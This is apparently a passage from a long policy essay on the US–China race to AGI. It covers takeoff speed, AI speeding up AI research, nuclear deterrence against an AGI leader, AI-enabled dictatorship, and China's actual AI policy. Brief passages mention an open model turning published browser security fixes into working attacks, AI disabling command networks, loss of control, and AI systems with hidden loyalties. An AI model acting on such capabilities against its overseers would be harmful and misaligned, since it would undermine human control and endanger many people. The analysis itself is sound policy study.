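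The charge of inconsistency seems right, but the claim that only a fast takeoff makes arriving first decisive is too strong. One reader of Astral Codex Ten objected that America's advantage in cars lasted from about 1900 until the 1960s, a period that included both world wars. By the second, roughly speaking, the Americans had more trucks than horses, while the reverse was true of the Germans. Others answered that Germany was short of trucks because it had less industry and less oil. That answer supports Alexander's point about inventions, since Karl Benz was German and this did Germany little good. It also suggests that a country can know exactly how to make something and still be unable to make enough of it for decades, and in AI the most likely shortage is of chips.

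Takeoff can also happen at intermediate speeds. If AI makes AI research ten times as fast, a six-month lead equals five years of progress at the old pace, roughly the gap between GPT-3 and the models of 2025. Even without an overnight jump in technology, the follower's AI might be almost useless against the leader's.

A lead can also grow without an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues describe economic loops in which better AI earns more money, which buys more chips and data, which produce better AI. A country whose companies got most of the world's AI revenue might steadily widen its lead. These loops run more slowly than those in software because they depend on customers and factories, so the country behind would have years to copy, subsidise or regroup.

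The other half of the dilemma also needs qualifying. Alexander says everyone he knows who expects a fast takeoff is a "doomer", but Aschenbrenner expects one and thinks the United States could come through it in control. Alexander is pessimistic because there would be no time to correct one system before the next. That reason is very strong if the takeoff lasts a night and weaker if each cycle of improvement takes two months. The case for racing is strongest if AI improves fast enough for a lead of a few months to matter but slowly enough for its makers to keep control. Such a range of speeds may exist, but nobody has shown how wide it is.

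Alexander also argues that even after a singularity that went well, it would hardly matter who had won. He thinks China put Uighurs in camps because it feared a revolt, and that a ruler with unlimited power would have nothing to fear. He adds that with so much wealth available, anyone who was not a sadist could let people live as they liked. This is the least convincing part of the essay, because governments have also persecuted people out of conviction, and Alexander admits that the clause about sadists "is doing a lot of work".

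### The lead and the loop in late 2026

Most measurements of the lead compare closed models, which companies sell access to, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. This serves as a proxy for comparing America with China because the open models that attracted attention in the year before February 2026 all came from China, according to *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (Lambert, 2026). Lambert adds that every four to six months a new open model prompts people to say the gap has never been smaller.

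Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the best open models had been four months behind the best closed ones on average since January 2026, compared with its October 2025 estimate of around three months. The four-month gap was 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one score, or about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists larger gaps of about seven months in reasoning about how to assemble IKEA furniture and, according to an October 2026 analysis, six to seven months in cyber capabilities.

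The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as an American model from February on narrow cyber tasks, and about as well as a model from the previous November on longer ones. AISI therefore put the gap at four to seven months, compared with six to ten for earlier open models. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model for cyber work at its release but found it significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

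A four-month gap can still mean a significant difference in capability. In April 2026, two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had observed. A model that matched the February frontier in June was only four months behind, but the jumps happened during those months. A model can also trail the frontier and still be dangerous. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3, a later version, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at about $1,000 each, before users received the fixes.

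These figures all compare released models. A laboratory's best system may be doing research inside the company months before outsiders can test it, and China's best closed models may be ahead of its open ones. The gap between unreleased systems, which outsiders know least about, would matter most during a takeoff.

The best available evidence on the loop itself is a calculation by a group of economists led by Tom Cunningham of METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do. They ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the supply of people and chips stopped growing. In recent years, research effort at the leading laboratories and the efficiency of their algorithms have both roughly tripled each year, so doubling effort has yielded about a doubling of efficiency. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's ECI score. The loop therefore sustains itself if a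 4.5-point gain is enough to double research effort again, which requires each point to raise effort by about 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure is about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI helped engineers. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to about 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham's team thinks fourfold is very likely an overestimate, and METR's own survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain would imply only about 4% per point.

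The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. Using that number in their formula, with the others unchanged, lowers the threshold to about 7%, which is below 9% but still above 4%. So the loop is probably not self-sustaining yet, though the margin depends on which survey and growth estimate one believes.

They also think the loop is getting stronger. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. When Anthropic compared its models with its human researchers at making research decisions, Claude models from 2025 did better half the time, and Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time. Anthropic's engineers also merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024,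 although more code does not necessarily mean more progress. Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that some AI system will be able to build its own successor unaided by the end of 2028. Even that would not guarantee acceleration, because each successor could be a smaller improvement than the last.

Ord shows mathematically that whether growth explodes depends on the whole course of the loop, so a measurement over one stretch can't confirm or rule out an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues also expect any acceleration in the near future to be narrow, coming first in work such as software and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and perhaps not in work that needs judgement or experience of the world. A country could then be far ahead in improving algorithms but only slightly ahead in most other things.

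For now, the leader gains a modest advantage from using its better AI to do AI research. If each ECI point raises research productivity by 9%, an 8-point lead makes the leader's AI about twice as useful for research as the follower's. If each point raises it by 4%, the leader's AI is about 1.4 times as useful.

### Spending a lead on safety

The reader who objected to Alexander's history agrees with Buchanan and Aschenbrenner that a lead can provide time for safety work. The reader cites nuclear technology, where the United States was so far ahead that it could develop safety procedures and then press other countries to adopt them.

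Many safety measures would slow developers so little that they don't need a lead to adopt them. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the effect of the rules that safety advocates propose at "maybe 1-2%", compared with a tenfold American advantage in computing power. If this means 2% less computing power for training, the rules would set developers back by about five days, because the amount they use to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010.

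A pause would shorten the lead much more. The six-month delay that Aschenbrenner would accept is longer than the four-month lead that Epoch AI measured, and it would use up most of the seven months in AISI's upper estimate. A cautious government would also keep some months in reserve in case the estimates were wrong. On current figures, the United States could therefore pause for perhaps two or three months without falling behind, or longer if China paused too.

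It isn't clear who could decide to spend those months, because the lead belongs to the country but separate companies build the models. Suppose that the best American company is two months ahead of the second and six months ahead of its best Chinese competitor. If it stops for three months to study a worrying model, the second company overtakes it after two. By then the country's lead has shrunk from six months to four, and the American frontier is advancing again before the study is finished. Only the government, or all the leading companies together, could decide to use the national lead for a pause. The government veto that Amodei proposes would be one way of doing so.

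A pause also seems to reduce the leader's advantage more when AI is improving faster. A one-month delay reduces that advantage by about 11% if capability doubles every six months, and by half if it doubles every month. Pausing early doesn't really avoid this loss, since a month the leader gives up now will still be missing from its lead when the takeoff begins. But the loss is much easier to see during the takeoff, which is also when researchers most need the time. If they take three months to understand a model while capability is doubling monthly, the laboratory will have one eight times as capable by the time they finish.

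A government that has been racing is therefore badly placed to stop. It built its lead because it believed that a few months could decide everything, and that belief becomes more plausible just when it would need to use up those months by stopping. Racing also shrinks the lead. Companies release models early to fund the next ones, which gives rivals more to distil, and companies in a hurry have less time to protect their model weights from spies.

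Deciding in advance when to stop would help. Ord mentions limits on how much AI capability may increase each month and mandatory pauses when it reaches certain levels. He also suggests that governments might require labs to report how long each cycle of the loop takes. At present, a government would struggle to set such limits well. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much computing power labs use to run AI for their own research, which is one of the main figures needed to estimate the loop's speed.

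## Whether the first state to reach AGI could dominate the others

A lead in AI gives a state better software than its rivals. To dominate them, the state has to turn that software into discoveries, the discoveries into weapons, and the weapons into forces that can win a war without provoking unbearable retaliation. It has to do this before its rivals catch up.

What the first state to reach AGI would have to achieve depends on what counts as domination. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes "subnuclear dominance" from a "strategic monopoly". A state with subnuclear dominance could subdue its enemies in most conflicts but would still have to fear their nuclear weapons, whereas a state with a strategic monopoly could overcome those too. Only a strategic monopoly is a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense, but most of the evidence about AI's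 military promise concerns subnuclear dominance.

### From software to armed force

Suppose it normally takes five years to work out how ten thousand drones can fight as a coordinated swarm, two years to build the factories and one year to train the troops. If AI does the research in a week, the project still takes just over three years, and speeding up the research further would save only days.

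The political scientist James Fearon also uses drone swarms as an example, in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He accepts that some solutions, such as the design of a new vaccine, can be useful almost at once. But he argues that a new weapon requires factories, production processes and many small decisions, and that an army must make many more decisions before it can use the weapon in combat. The people who make those decisions want different things and don't share everything they know. Fearon doubts that intelligence alone can remove that difficulty.

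The robot factories that Aschenbrenner expects would remove much of the delay. But even if they made the economy grow by tens of percent a year, as he thinks they might, a short lead would give a country only a small advantage in output. If two equal economies both start growing by 30% a year, one six months before the other, the early one stays about 14% larger. To become ten times as large before its rival started growing, it would need a head start of nearly nine years.

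Cyberattacks avoid most of these delays because software doesn't have to be manufactured. Aschenbrenner thinks the first superintelligent systems might be able to shut down an enemy's military by hacking, even before they were widely deployed. Fearon agrees that if a state could disable its enemy's networks while securing its own, this could greatly help a conventional attack, at least for a while, but he doesn't know whether it is realistic. The victim would start repairing its systems immediately, so the attacker would have to exploit the outage mostly with soldiers and equipment it already had.

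### The Gulf War comparison

Aschenbrenner uses the Gulf War of 1991 to show what a technological lead can do. By his figures, Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, and the American-led coalition barely matched it in troops, tanks and artillery. The coalition still won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner credits a lead of 20 to 30 years in useful but not miraculous technologies such as guided bombs, early stealth aircraft and better tank sights.

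He expects superintelligence to produce more than ten ordinary years of military progress each year, so a lead of two or three years would match the coalition's.

That conversion equates knowledge with equipment. By 1991 the coalition had built its guided bombs and tank sights and trained its crews to use them. A state two years ahead in superintelligence might have the weapon designs of 2060 but mostly the army of 2030. The 100-hour ground war also followed more than five weeks of bombing and several months in which the coalition assembled its forces in Saudi Arabia without interference. A great power that expected an attack would probably make better use of those months than Iraq did.

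A bigger problem is that the coalition did not dominate Iraq even though Iraq had no nuclear weapons. It drove Iraq out of Kuwait and stopped, and Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another twelve years. The war is good evidence that a moderate lead in technology can let one side destroy a large army, but it provides very little evidence about an enemy that can destroy the winner's cities while losing on the battlefield.

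Aschenbrenner's more recent example is Iran's attack on Israel with 300 missiles, of which he says Israel and its allies intercepted 99%. That is an excellent result against conventional explosives, but if all 300 missiles had carried nuclear warheads, three would have got through.

### Submarines, missiles and launch orders

Aschenbrenner nevertheless thinks a lead of a couple of years in superintelligence would defeat even a nuclear deterrent. He says better sensors could find the quietest submarines, mouse-sized drones could infiltrate the enemy country and sabotage its nuclear forces, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. Hendrycks and colleagues list similar possibilities, such as AI that locates all of an enemy's mobile launchers and AI that uses elaborate deceptions to hide an attacker's intentions.

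Fearon replies that none of this is likely to work reliably, even with superintelligence. He argues that nuclear weapons let a state devastate an enemy's population without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a minuscule economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. An enemy that grew ten times richer through AI would still face this deterrent. To overcome it, the enemy would have to use AI to destroy nearly all of a country's nuclear weapons before they could be launched, or to stop nearly all of them from reaching their targets.

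Fearon's chapter suggests countermeasures for each of the main ways of doing this.

| Target | What AI might do | How the defender could respond |
|---|---|---|
| Submarines | Combine data from many sensors until the oceans are "transparent" | Use decoys, or keep submarines in large lakes such as Superior or Baikal |
| Mobile launchers and bombers | Track all of them at once | Multiply decoys, hide bombers or keep them in the air, bury spare weapons |
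| Missiles in flight | Guide enough interceptors to stop every warhead | Use missiles that change course at random, or deliver bombs by sea or by smuggling |
| Command systems | Break into the networks that carry launch orders | Isolate the networks, use printed code tables, program missiles before launch |

The defender has an advantage because the attacker needs nearly everything to go right. Suppose an attacker has to destroy 200 weapons and has a 99% chance with each. If the chances are independent, it destroys all 200 only about 13% of the time, and on average it misses two. With a 99.9% chance, it destroys all 200 about 82% of the time. The attacker would also have trouble knowing whether its real chance was closer to 99% or 99.9%, because nobody could rehearse such an attack under real conditions.

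But the chances may not be independent. If all the launchers depend on the same faulty software, one cyberattack might disable every one of them. Attacks on command systems are therefore the hardest threat for Fearon to dismiss. He answers that the damage would probably be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before its enemy recovered. He also thinks states can isolate their nuclear command much more thoroughly than they do today.

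A first strike does not need to be certain to tempt someone. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for the temptation. Let π be the probability that a strike disarms the enemy, *D* the damage from retaliation if it fails, *I* the cost of acting and *V* the value of success. Striking is worthwhile only if

*V* > (*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / π

If *I* is small, a strike with a 90% chance of success is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than a ninth of the damage. At 99%, the prize has to be worth only more than a ninety-ninth of the damage. Better AI could therefore weaken deterrence considerably without making a strike safe. The paper's model of a race to AGI leaves out retaliation because it assumes that whoever gets there first dominates in every domain. But if Fearon is right, a nuclear-armed loser could still retaliate.

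Some objections to Fearon are harder to answer. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that humans guessing whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear state may be like gorillas guessing how humans could defeat them. Fearon admits that he has no answer to some hypothetical powers, such as controlling the minds of a country's leaders. But he points out that if we assume AI could have any power that physics permits, racing makes no sense either, because nobody could trust even their own government with it. Anyone who cites such powers as a reason to race therefore also needs a reason to think that the winner would use them well.

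A more practical difficulty is that countermeasures only help if they are ready before the attack. Fearon acknowledges that how quickly a state responds depends on its politics and organisation. Decoys might take months, but new missiles or submarine bases take years. A defender that waited until a rival was visibly pulling ahead might be too late, so his argument supports strengthening nuclear forces early. Some of his countermeasures are also dangerous. Smuggling small nuclear bombs into a rival's cities would preserve deterrence, but an accident or theft could kill enormous numbers of people.

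Even so, Fearon's argument seems strong enough to remove much of the fear that drives the race. If China reached AGI first, it could not safely invade the United States as long as enough American nuclear weapons could survive an attack. But the United States could lose a great deal without being conquered. Fearon compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which the sides bid by accepting risk. A state that cares less about what is at stake may drop out first. In a war over Taiwan, AI that improved China's targeting could help it disable American forces in the western Pacific, and Washington would then have to decide how much nuclear risk Taiwan was worth.

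### When the fear is mistaken

Deterrence depends on what leaders believe. In reply to Fearon, Rendall and colleagues argue that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis. Karl Mueller, in the same volume as Fearon, likewise argues that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more for stability than what AGI can do.

Suppose that Chinese commanders wrongly believe an American AI has located all their submarines and launchers. In a crisis, they have reason to disperse the launchers, shorten decision times and let local officers fire without orders from Beijing. American satellites then show the launchers moving, which might mean China is protecting its weapons or preparing to use them. Each side now has some reason to fire first, although neither could disarm the other. Rendall and colleagues add that a weaker nuclear state might hand launch decisions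 to AI, citing the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent.

AI also makes it harder to know who is stronger. Analysts can count aircraft and missiles, but Rendall and colleagues point out that tests of AI capability are imprecise and often wrong, so two states could both enter a war expecting to win. Hidden cyberattacks might make this worse, because a state could start a confrontation without knowing that its enemy was already inside its networks. But Fearon suggests that if both sides suspect their networks are compromised, neither can be confident that a complicated attack will work, so both may be more cautious. Which effect is larger probably depends on whether leaders suspect an intrusion or know nothing about it.

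Sarah Kreps, another contributor to that volume, thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which nobody knows how close the others are to AGI, and that reaching it faster and more openly might be safer. Openness would help, but racing states have strong reasons to hide their work, so her argument supports faster development only if they also agree to let others see it.

Fearon thinks a planned first strike is unlikely and worries more about mutual fear during a crisis. So seeking domination could harm the United States even if domination is impossible. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, point to Amodei's hope that democracies could use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". They think such language gives China and Russia a clear reason to worry. It could also give them a reason to attack the American programme before it succeeded.

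### How wide a gap would be needed

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that domination depends on the distance between competitors. If so, no single improvement in AI may be enough, but small advantages could add up, as they do in chess ratings. A player rated 100 points above an opponent can expect to score about 64%, while a player rated 800 points above can expect about 99%. If military AI works similarly, a state could become almost unbeatable after eight improvements, each comparable to a 100-point gain over its rival, even if none of them seemed decisive.

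This objection does not rule out sudden shifts, because even smooth improvements in AI may have some abrupt effects. For example, a slightly better sensor may be useless for finding submarines until its range is long enough to close the last gaps in a network, leaving submarines nowhere to hide. But supporters of racing need to explain which capabilities would have such abrupt effects, and why a rival a few months behind could not get them too or find a defence.

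Katzke and Futerman go further and say that a decisive military advantage requires an extremely rapid leap. If progress were gradual, they argue, rivals would keep pace or still have time to interfere when they saw they were losing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that rivals might keep pace if each increase in computing power and data brings less improvement than the last, because the leader then has to work harder for its next gain than the follower does to catch up. Better algorithms could offset these diminishing returns, and an intelligence explosion would require them to.

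America's nuclear monopoly shows that a temporary lead may achieve little. Drexel (2026), in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, notes that many of the bomb's developers expected a lasting advantage but that the monopoly ended after four years. During those years the Soviet Union tightened its control over eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin. The United States had few bombs at first and did not want another world war, so its experience does not prove that a monopoly could never be decisive, but the state holding one must be willing as well as able to use it.

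Ding and Dafoe (2021) argue in *Engines of Power* that comparing AI with the atomic bomb is misleading. They treat AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity. Such technologies keep improving, spread into many uses and deliver their full benefits only when other technologies change with them. Factory owners gained little from simply replacing a steam engine with an electric motor, and saw large gains only when they redesigned their factories so that each machine had its own motor.

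Ding and Dafoe think armed forces go through the same process. The electric dynamo dates from 1871, but armed forces took decades to adopt electricity for radios, searchlights, submarines and gun controls. Electricity also helped them indirectly, by making the factories that supplied them more productive. Russia was the first to use electronic countermeasures in combat, in 1904, but it had too few engineers and too little electrical industry to exploit electricity as widely as Britain did. Russia's electricity production per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930.

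The Russian case is evidence against sudden domination through a single invention, but it does not show that falling behind is harmless. Ding and Dafoe reject the idea that countries lagging in a general-purpose technology inevitably catch up, because a country with a strong industrial base can benefit from every new application. An advantage in AI might therefore build up slowly and last a long time. That is a good reason to maintain a broad industrial base, but a poor reason to sacrifice safety for an extra month's lead in frontier AI.

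The main weakness of the comparison is that people did all the work of adapting to electricity. If AI can redesign factories, write training manuals and run exercises in simulation, adapting to AI could be much quicker. How much quicker is uncertain, because people would still have to build the factories, approve the budgets and change how their organisations work, at least until robots and AI took over those jobs too.

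In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre apply similar reasoning to today's rivalry. They describe five simultaneous contests between the United States and China. The two countries compete to invent the best AI, to use it in their armed forces and intelligence agencies, to spread it through their economies and to supply the technology that other countries' AI runs on. The fifth contest is a "race to the bottom" on safety, which Kahl and Mitre want both countries to avoid.

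Kahl and Mitre think the United States has a narrow lead in invention but is much weaker in the other four. The Pentagon buys technology slowly and gets late access to the best models, while China's government pushes civilian technology into military use. China also installs more industrial robots than any other country and has some factories that run day and night without workers. The United States could therefore invent better weapons while China builds and fields more of them. They conclude that being first may not be decisive and that success depends on who uses AI most effectively.

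This is convincing if AI continues to improve at something like its present pace. If takeoff were fast enough, the winner of the first contest might use its AI to win most of the others, and the five contests would effectively become one. The list's usefulness therefore depends on how fast one expects takeoff to be. But even a government that expected a fast takeoff would have some reason to work on military adoption and factories in advance, since a lead in software is most likely to stall there.

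### Whether it would matter who won

Even if one state could dominate the rest, the argument for racing requires that it matter a great deal which state wins. The usual reason given is that a victorious dictatorship might never end. Aschenbrenner imagines robot police and soldiers, along with AI that checks every citizen for dissent and detects lies almost perfectly. Hendrycks and colleagues also warn of an "unshakable totalitarian regime".

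Dictatorships have ended when soldiers refused to fire on crowds, officers staged coups, foreign armies invaded, economies collapsed, or rulers died without an accepted heir. Obedient machines could prevent mutinies and most coups, and they could keep an economy running through strikes. A dictatorship that ruled the world would have no foreign army to fear. Succession seems harder to automate, because someone has to give the machines new orders when the ruler dies, and several people may want that role. Calling such a dictatorship "permanent" may therefore be too strong, but one that lasted for centuries would still be terrible.

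Controlling one's own population is also much easier than dominating the world. Citizens have no submarines or missiles, so Fearon's countermeasures do not protect them. A government could entrench itself with much weaker AI than it would need to disarm a nuclear rival. It would not need to reach AGI first either, because its domestic surveillance does not have to be better than another country's. This makes the fear of dictatorship a weaker reason to race. If the United States reached AGI first, the Chinese government could still use slightly older AI against its own people, unless the United States was prepared to stop it by force.

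An American victory also might not advance freedom elsewhere. Drexel doubts that a country's values spread automatically with its technology. American engineers designed the internet to resist central control, but China turned it into a tool for censorship and surveillance, with help from American companies. He thinks China has a clear plan for making AI serve its political system, while the United States mostly reacts to what its companies produce. If he is right, a democracy that wants AI to support democracy has to design and promote it for that purpose, and racing may distract from that work.

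Katzke and Futerman reply that an American project could end American democracy. A superintelligence strong enough to defeat foreign armies would also give whoever controlled it a decisive advantage over everyone else in the United States. Control might rest with a single company, the head of a government project or part of the security establishment. A successful coup would become far more likely, and democracy would depend on the goodwill and competence of a few people.

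A president could use AI that does the work of soldiers, police and officials to arrest judges or break up demonstrations. American presidents have controlled nuclear weapons for eighty years without becoming dictators, but those weapons cannot be used for such tasks. AI would also weaken the safeguard that Amodei worries about, the ability of soldiers and officials to refuse orders. Katzke and Futerman argue that a superintelligence would therefore need to follow moral or constitutional principles that override its operators' instructions, but they doubt whether any set of safeguards could make so much power compatible with democracy.

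That pessimism may go too far. Several companies in the United States build leading AI systems, and if those systems remained comparable, no one person would control all that power. Congress and the courts could require several independent people to approve dangerous uses, and outside inspectors could check AI systems for hidden loyalties. But Katzke and Futerman point out that a race makes such protections harder to create, because it calls for speed and secrecy. Combining the companies' work in one secret national project might help the United States win, but it would also remove the rivalry that keeps any one company from becoming too powerful.

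Someone forced to choose between an American and a Chinese victory could reasonably prefer the American one. The United States still has elections, courts and a free press that could restrain those who controlled AI, while China would start with one party already in charge. But the difference between the two victories is smaller than the difference between democracy and dictatorship, because winning could itself make the United States less democratic. A world in which neither country dominated might be better than either victory.

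### Countries in neither camp

Most countries will not build the first AGI and will have no say in the government that does. Fearon's argument offers them little reassurance, since only nine states have nuclear weapons. He expects improvements in AI to help armies take territory mainly from countries without nuclear weapons, though he also thinks AI will generally favour defenders. A country with neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed ally could face an enemy with subnuclear dominance and have no means of retaliation.

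A third country would probably be safest if neither rival could dominate, whichever one it preferred. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about a race to very powerful AI, in which the states falling behind regularly turned to military conflict. The game's designers observed that any state outside the winner's alliances could see the winner's AI as a threat to its existence, particularly without a prior agreement protecting its independence. Promises about how the winner would treat other countries could therefore reduce the danger, but only if those countries had reason to believe them.

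In the meantime, competition gives these countries some bargaining power. Kahl and Mitre say that American investment goes mainly to wealthy partners, which leaves much of Africa, Asia and Latin America underserved. China offers those regions subsidised infrastructure and "good enough" AI. A government there can play one supplier off against the other, which it could not do if either country won the whole market. Kahl and Mitre worry that Chinese systems will bring surveillance and censorship. Some governments may want those features, so rulers and citizens can have opposing interests in who supplies their country's AI.

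A country that doubted both rivals' promises might look for protection of its own. If nuclear weapons remain the best defence against a state with AGI, countries without them have a new reason to want them. Fearon thinks AGI might also make the weapons easier to acquire.

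## Whether China is racing to AGI

Fear that China will win gives the United States a reason to hurry only if China is trying to reach AGI first or is likely to start. A government guided by that aim would probably show it by putting public money into training frontier models, gathering scarce chips and the best researchers in a few places, and keeping the results secret. Its plans would name AGI as a goal, and its leaders would press officials to reach it.

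Public statements are weak evidence of whether China is racing, because they commit a government to little, and one that was racing might keep quiet to avoid alarming its rival. How China uses its chips is stronger evidence, because a chip that runs a hospital's software is not training a frontier model. Secrecy is hard to judge from outside, since a perfectly secret programme would look the same as no programme.

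### Money, chips and researchers

ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, from April 2025, is a staged debate between a "Believer", who thinks China is racing to beat the United States to AGI, and a "Skeptic", who doubts it. Much of the Believer's case is about money. In January 2025 the Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan of support for AI over five years. Alibaba then promised to spend more on cloud and AI hardware over three years than it had on all capital investment in the previous decade. The Skeptic converts these sums to yearly figures and compares them with American ones.

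| Spending | Total | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of China, support for the AI industry | $140 billion over five years | $28 billion |
| Alibaba, cloud and AI hardware | $52.4 billion over three years | $17.5 billion |
| Stargate, the data-centre project for OpenAI | | $100 billion (intended) |
| Amazon, capital spending in 2024 | | $77.8 billion |
| Microsoft, capital spending in 2024 | | $75.6 billion |
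| Google, capital spending in 2024 | | $52.6 billion |

The figures for Amazon, Microsoft and Google include things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. The Bank of China's money is also for much more than frontier models, including robotics, new materials and biomanufacturing, though the bank's chairman named computing centres as a priority. China's industry ministry funded work on "AGI" in a round that also covered the metaverse. The AGI projects it described involved data centres with 1,024 chips, about a hundredth of the size of the largest American clusters at the time.

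The Believer answers that China would build clusters of 100,000 chips if American export controls allowed it. DeepSeek's chief executive seems to agree. At a debate covered in IT Brief New Zealand, Lindsay Gorman of the German Marshall Fund quoted him as saying, "Money has never been the problem for us," and blaming the ban on advanced chips instead. The Skeptic replies that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several such clusters, but spread them across many small clusters that were often partly idle.

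The Skeptic's argument seems stronger. A country racing with too few chips would have more reason to pool them than a country with plenty. Joining different kinds of chips from different owners is difficult, so the fact that China's chips were scattered is not conclusive, but it suggests that nobody in Beijing had made pooling them a priority.

Transformer reported in 2026 that the Chinese government had still made no concerted move to centralise computing power. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that Chinese laboratories have too few advanced chips and too little capital to put all their resources into scaling. She thinks spreading AI through industry suits the country better, because it has strong manufacturers and plenty of data from particular sectors. If she is right, China's restraint is partly due to its shortages of chips and capital, and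 might end if those shortages ease.

China's leading researchers also work for competing companies rather than a single project. In January 2026, Tsinghua University and the AI company Zhipu (Z.ai) held the AGI-Next summit in Beijing. According to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026), the speakers included leading figures from Zhipu, Moonshot, Alibaba and Tencent, and a well-known Chinese technology account published a transcript. Rendall and colleagues likewise see nothing yet like the secrecy of the nuclear arms race.

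Chinese companies give away many of their best models. The government would be unlikely to allow this if it expected a few months' lead to bring world domination. But a country that was behind might still favour openness, because free models attract users and reduce the income of the companies that are ahead. The releases are therefore stronger evidence against a secret national project than against a wish to catch up.

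### Plans and speeches

The "AI Plus" initiative is the most comprehensive statement of China's national AI strategy. According to Transformer, it does not mention AGI or superintelligence. It aims to use AI across the economy, most urgently to raise growth and cope with an ageing population. The current five-year plan, released in March 2026, does say that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". This commits China to research without setting a date or favouring a method.

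The Chinese term for AGI is ambiguous because it can also mean "general-purpose AI", which could describe any system that does many different tasks. The Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, called for the development of AGI in spring 2023, soon after ChatGPT appeared. ChinaTalk's Believer sees this as a turning point. The Skeptic points to an article in the party newspaper *People's Daily* a couple of months later, which explained the term by contrasting general-purpose AI with specialised AI. The party uses such articles to show officials how to interpret a new policy.

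The Believer has a stronger quotation from February 2025, when Gao Wen, a scientist who once briefed Xi Jinping on AI, called AI the "strategic commanding height in great power competition". DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, met Xi and the premier, Li Qiang, within weeks of the company's breakthrough that winter. But hardware companies got the best seats at the meeting with Xi. The government's work report that March promoted AI Plus, the wide use of large models, and phones and computers with AI. Ding Xuexiang, the vice-premier who leads the party's science and technology commission, said that China would not "engage in unrestrained international competition".

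The Believer dismisses Ding's remark as diplomacy, and it may be. China's domestic plans are harder to dismiss because they are written for Chinese officials. If the leadership wanted ministries and provinces to put AGI first, it would have to tell them. A small secret project could bypass the plans, but one that used much of the country's computing power would probably need many of those officials to cooperate.

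The government has also been willing to slow companies down. Baidu had a chatbot demo ready in March 2023 but had to wait months for the internet regulator to finish its rules and grant a licence. China's AI safety standards explicitly cover loss of control, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, a podcast interview with Concordia AI's chief executive. The Believer argues that people worry about such risks only if they take very powerful AI seriously. That is true, but an official who feared losing control of AGI would also have reason not to rush towards it.

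In July 2026 Xi gave his most substantial speech on AI so far, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* discusses his support for open models and his insistence that AI must always remain under human control. Jordan Schneider, ChinaTalk's host, thinks almost all the Chinese policy documents he and his colleagues have seen treat AI as a "normal technology", one to make cheap, spread widely and export. He is skeptical of the speech's promises because China put economic pressure on South Korea within weeks of Xi promising openness at Davos in 2017.

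### What the laboratories want

Several Chinese companies say they want to build AGI. ChinaTalk quotes Liang of DeepSeek as saying "Our destination is AGI", while Yang Zhilin of Moonshot calls it the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, calls AGI the company's ultimate goal, but he describes it as AI with more than 80% of human capabilities. He wants it because wages make up half of the world's GDP. Robin Li of Baidu is more doubtful, saying that the best current AI is far from AGI and that nobody knows how to get there.

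In October 2025 NBC News reported that China was starting to talk about superintelligence and that some Americans had noticed. Rendall and colleagues still think China does not appear, at least in public, to be trying to reach superintelligence first, but they cite the report as a sign to the contrary. ChinaTalk had already quoted Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, on superintelligence research and his aim to "lead the world". Such statements are good evidence of what some founders want, but not of what the state is doing.

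These companies have much less to spend than their American rivals. Zhipu has raised about $2 billion, including from its stock-market listing, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Chinese scientists also disagree about how to reach AGI. Zhu Songchun, who leads an AGI institute in Beijing, doubts that making language models larger will be enough. He and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, argue that true AGI must be able to act in the physical world.

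ChinaTalk concluded that the Skeptic had the stronger case, especially about the government. It also found the question flawed because it treats China as a single actor, when founders dream of AGI, officials want practical results and investors waver.

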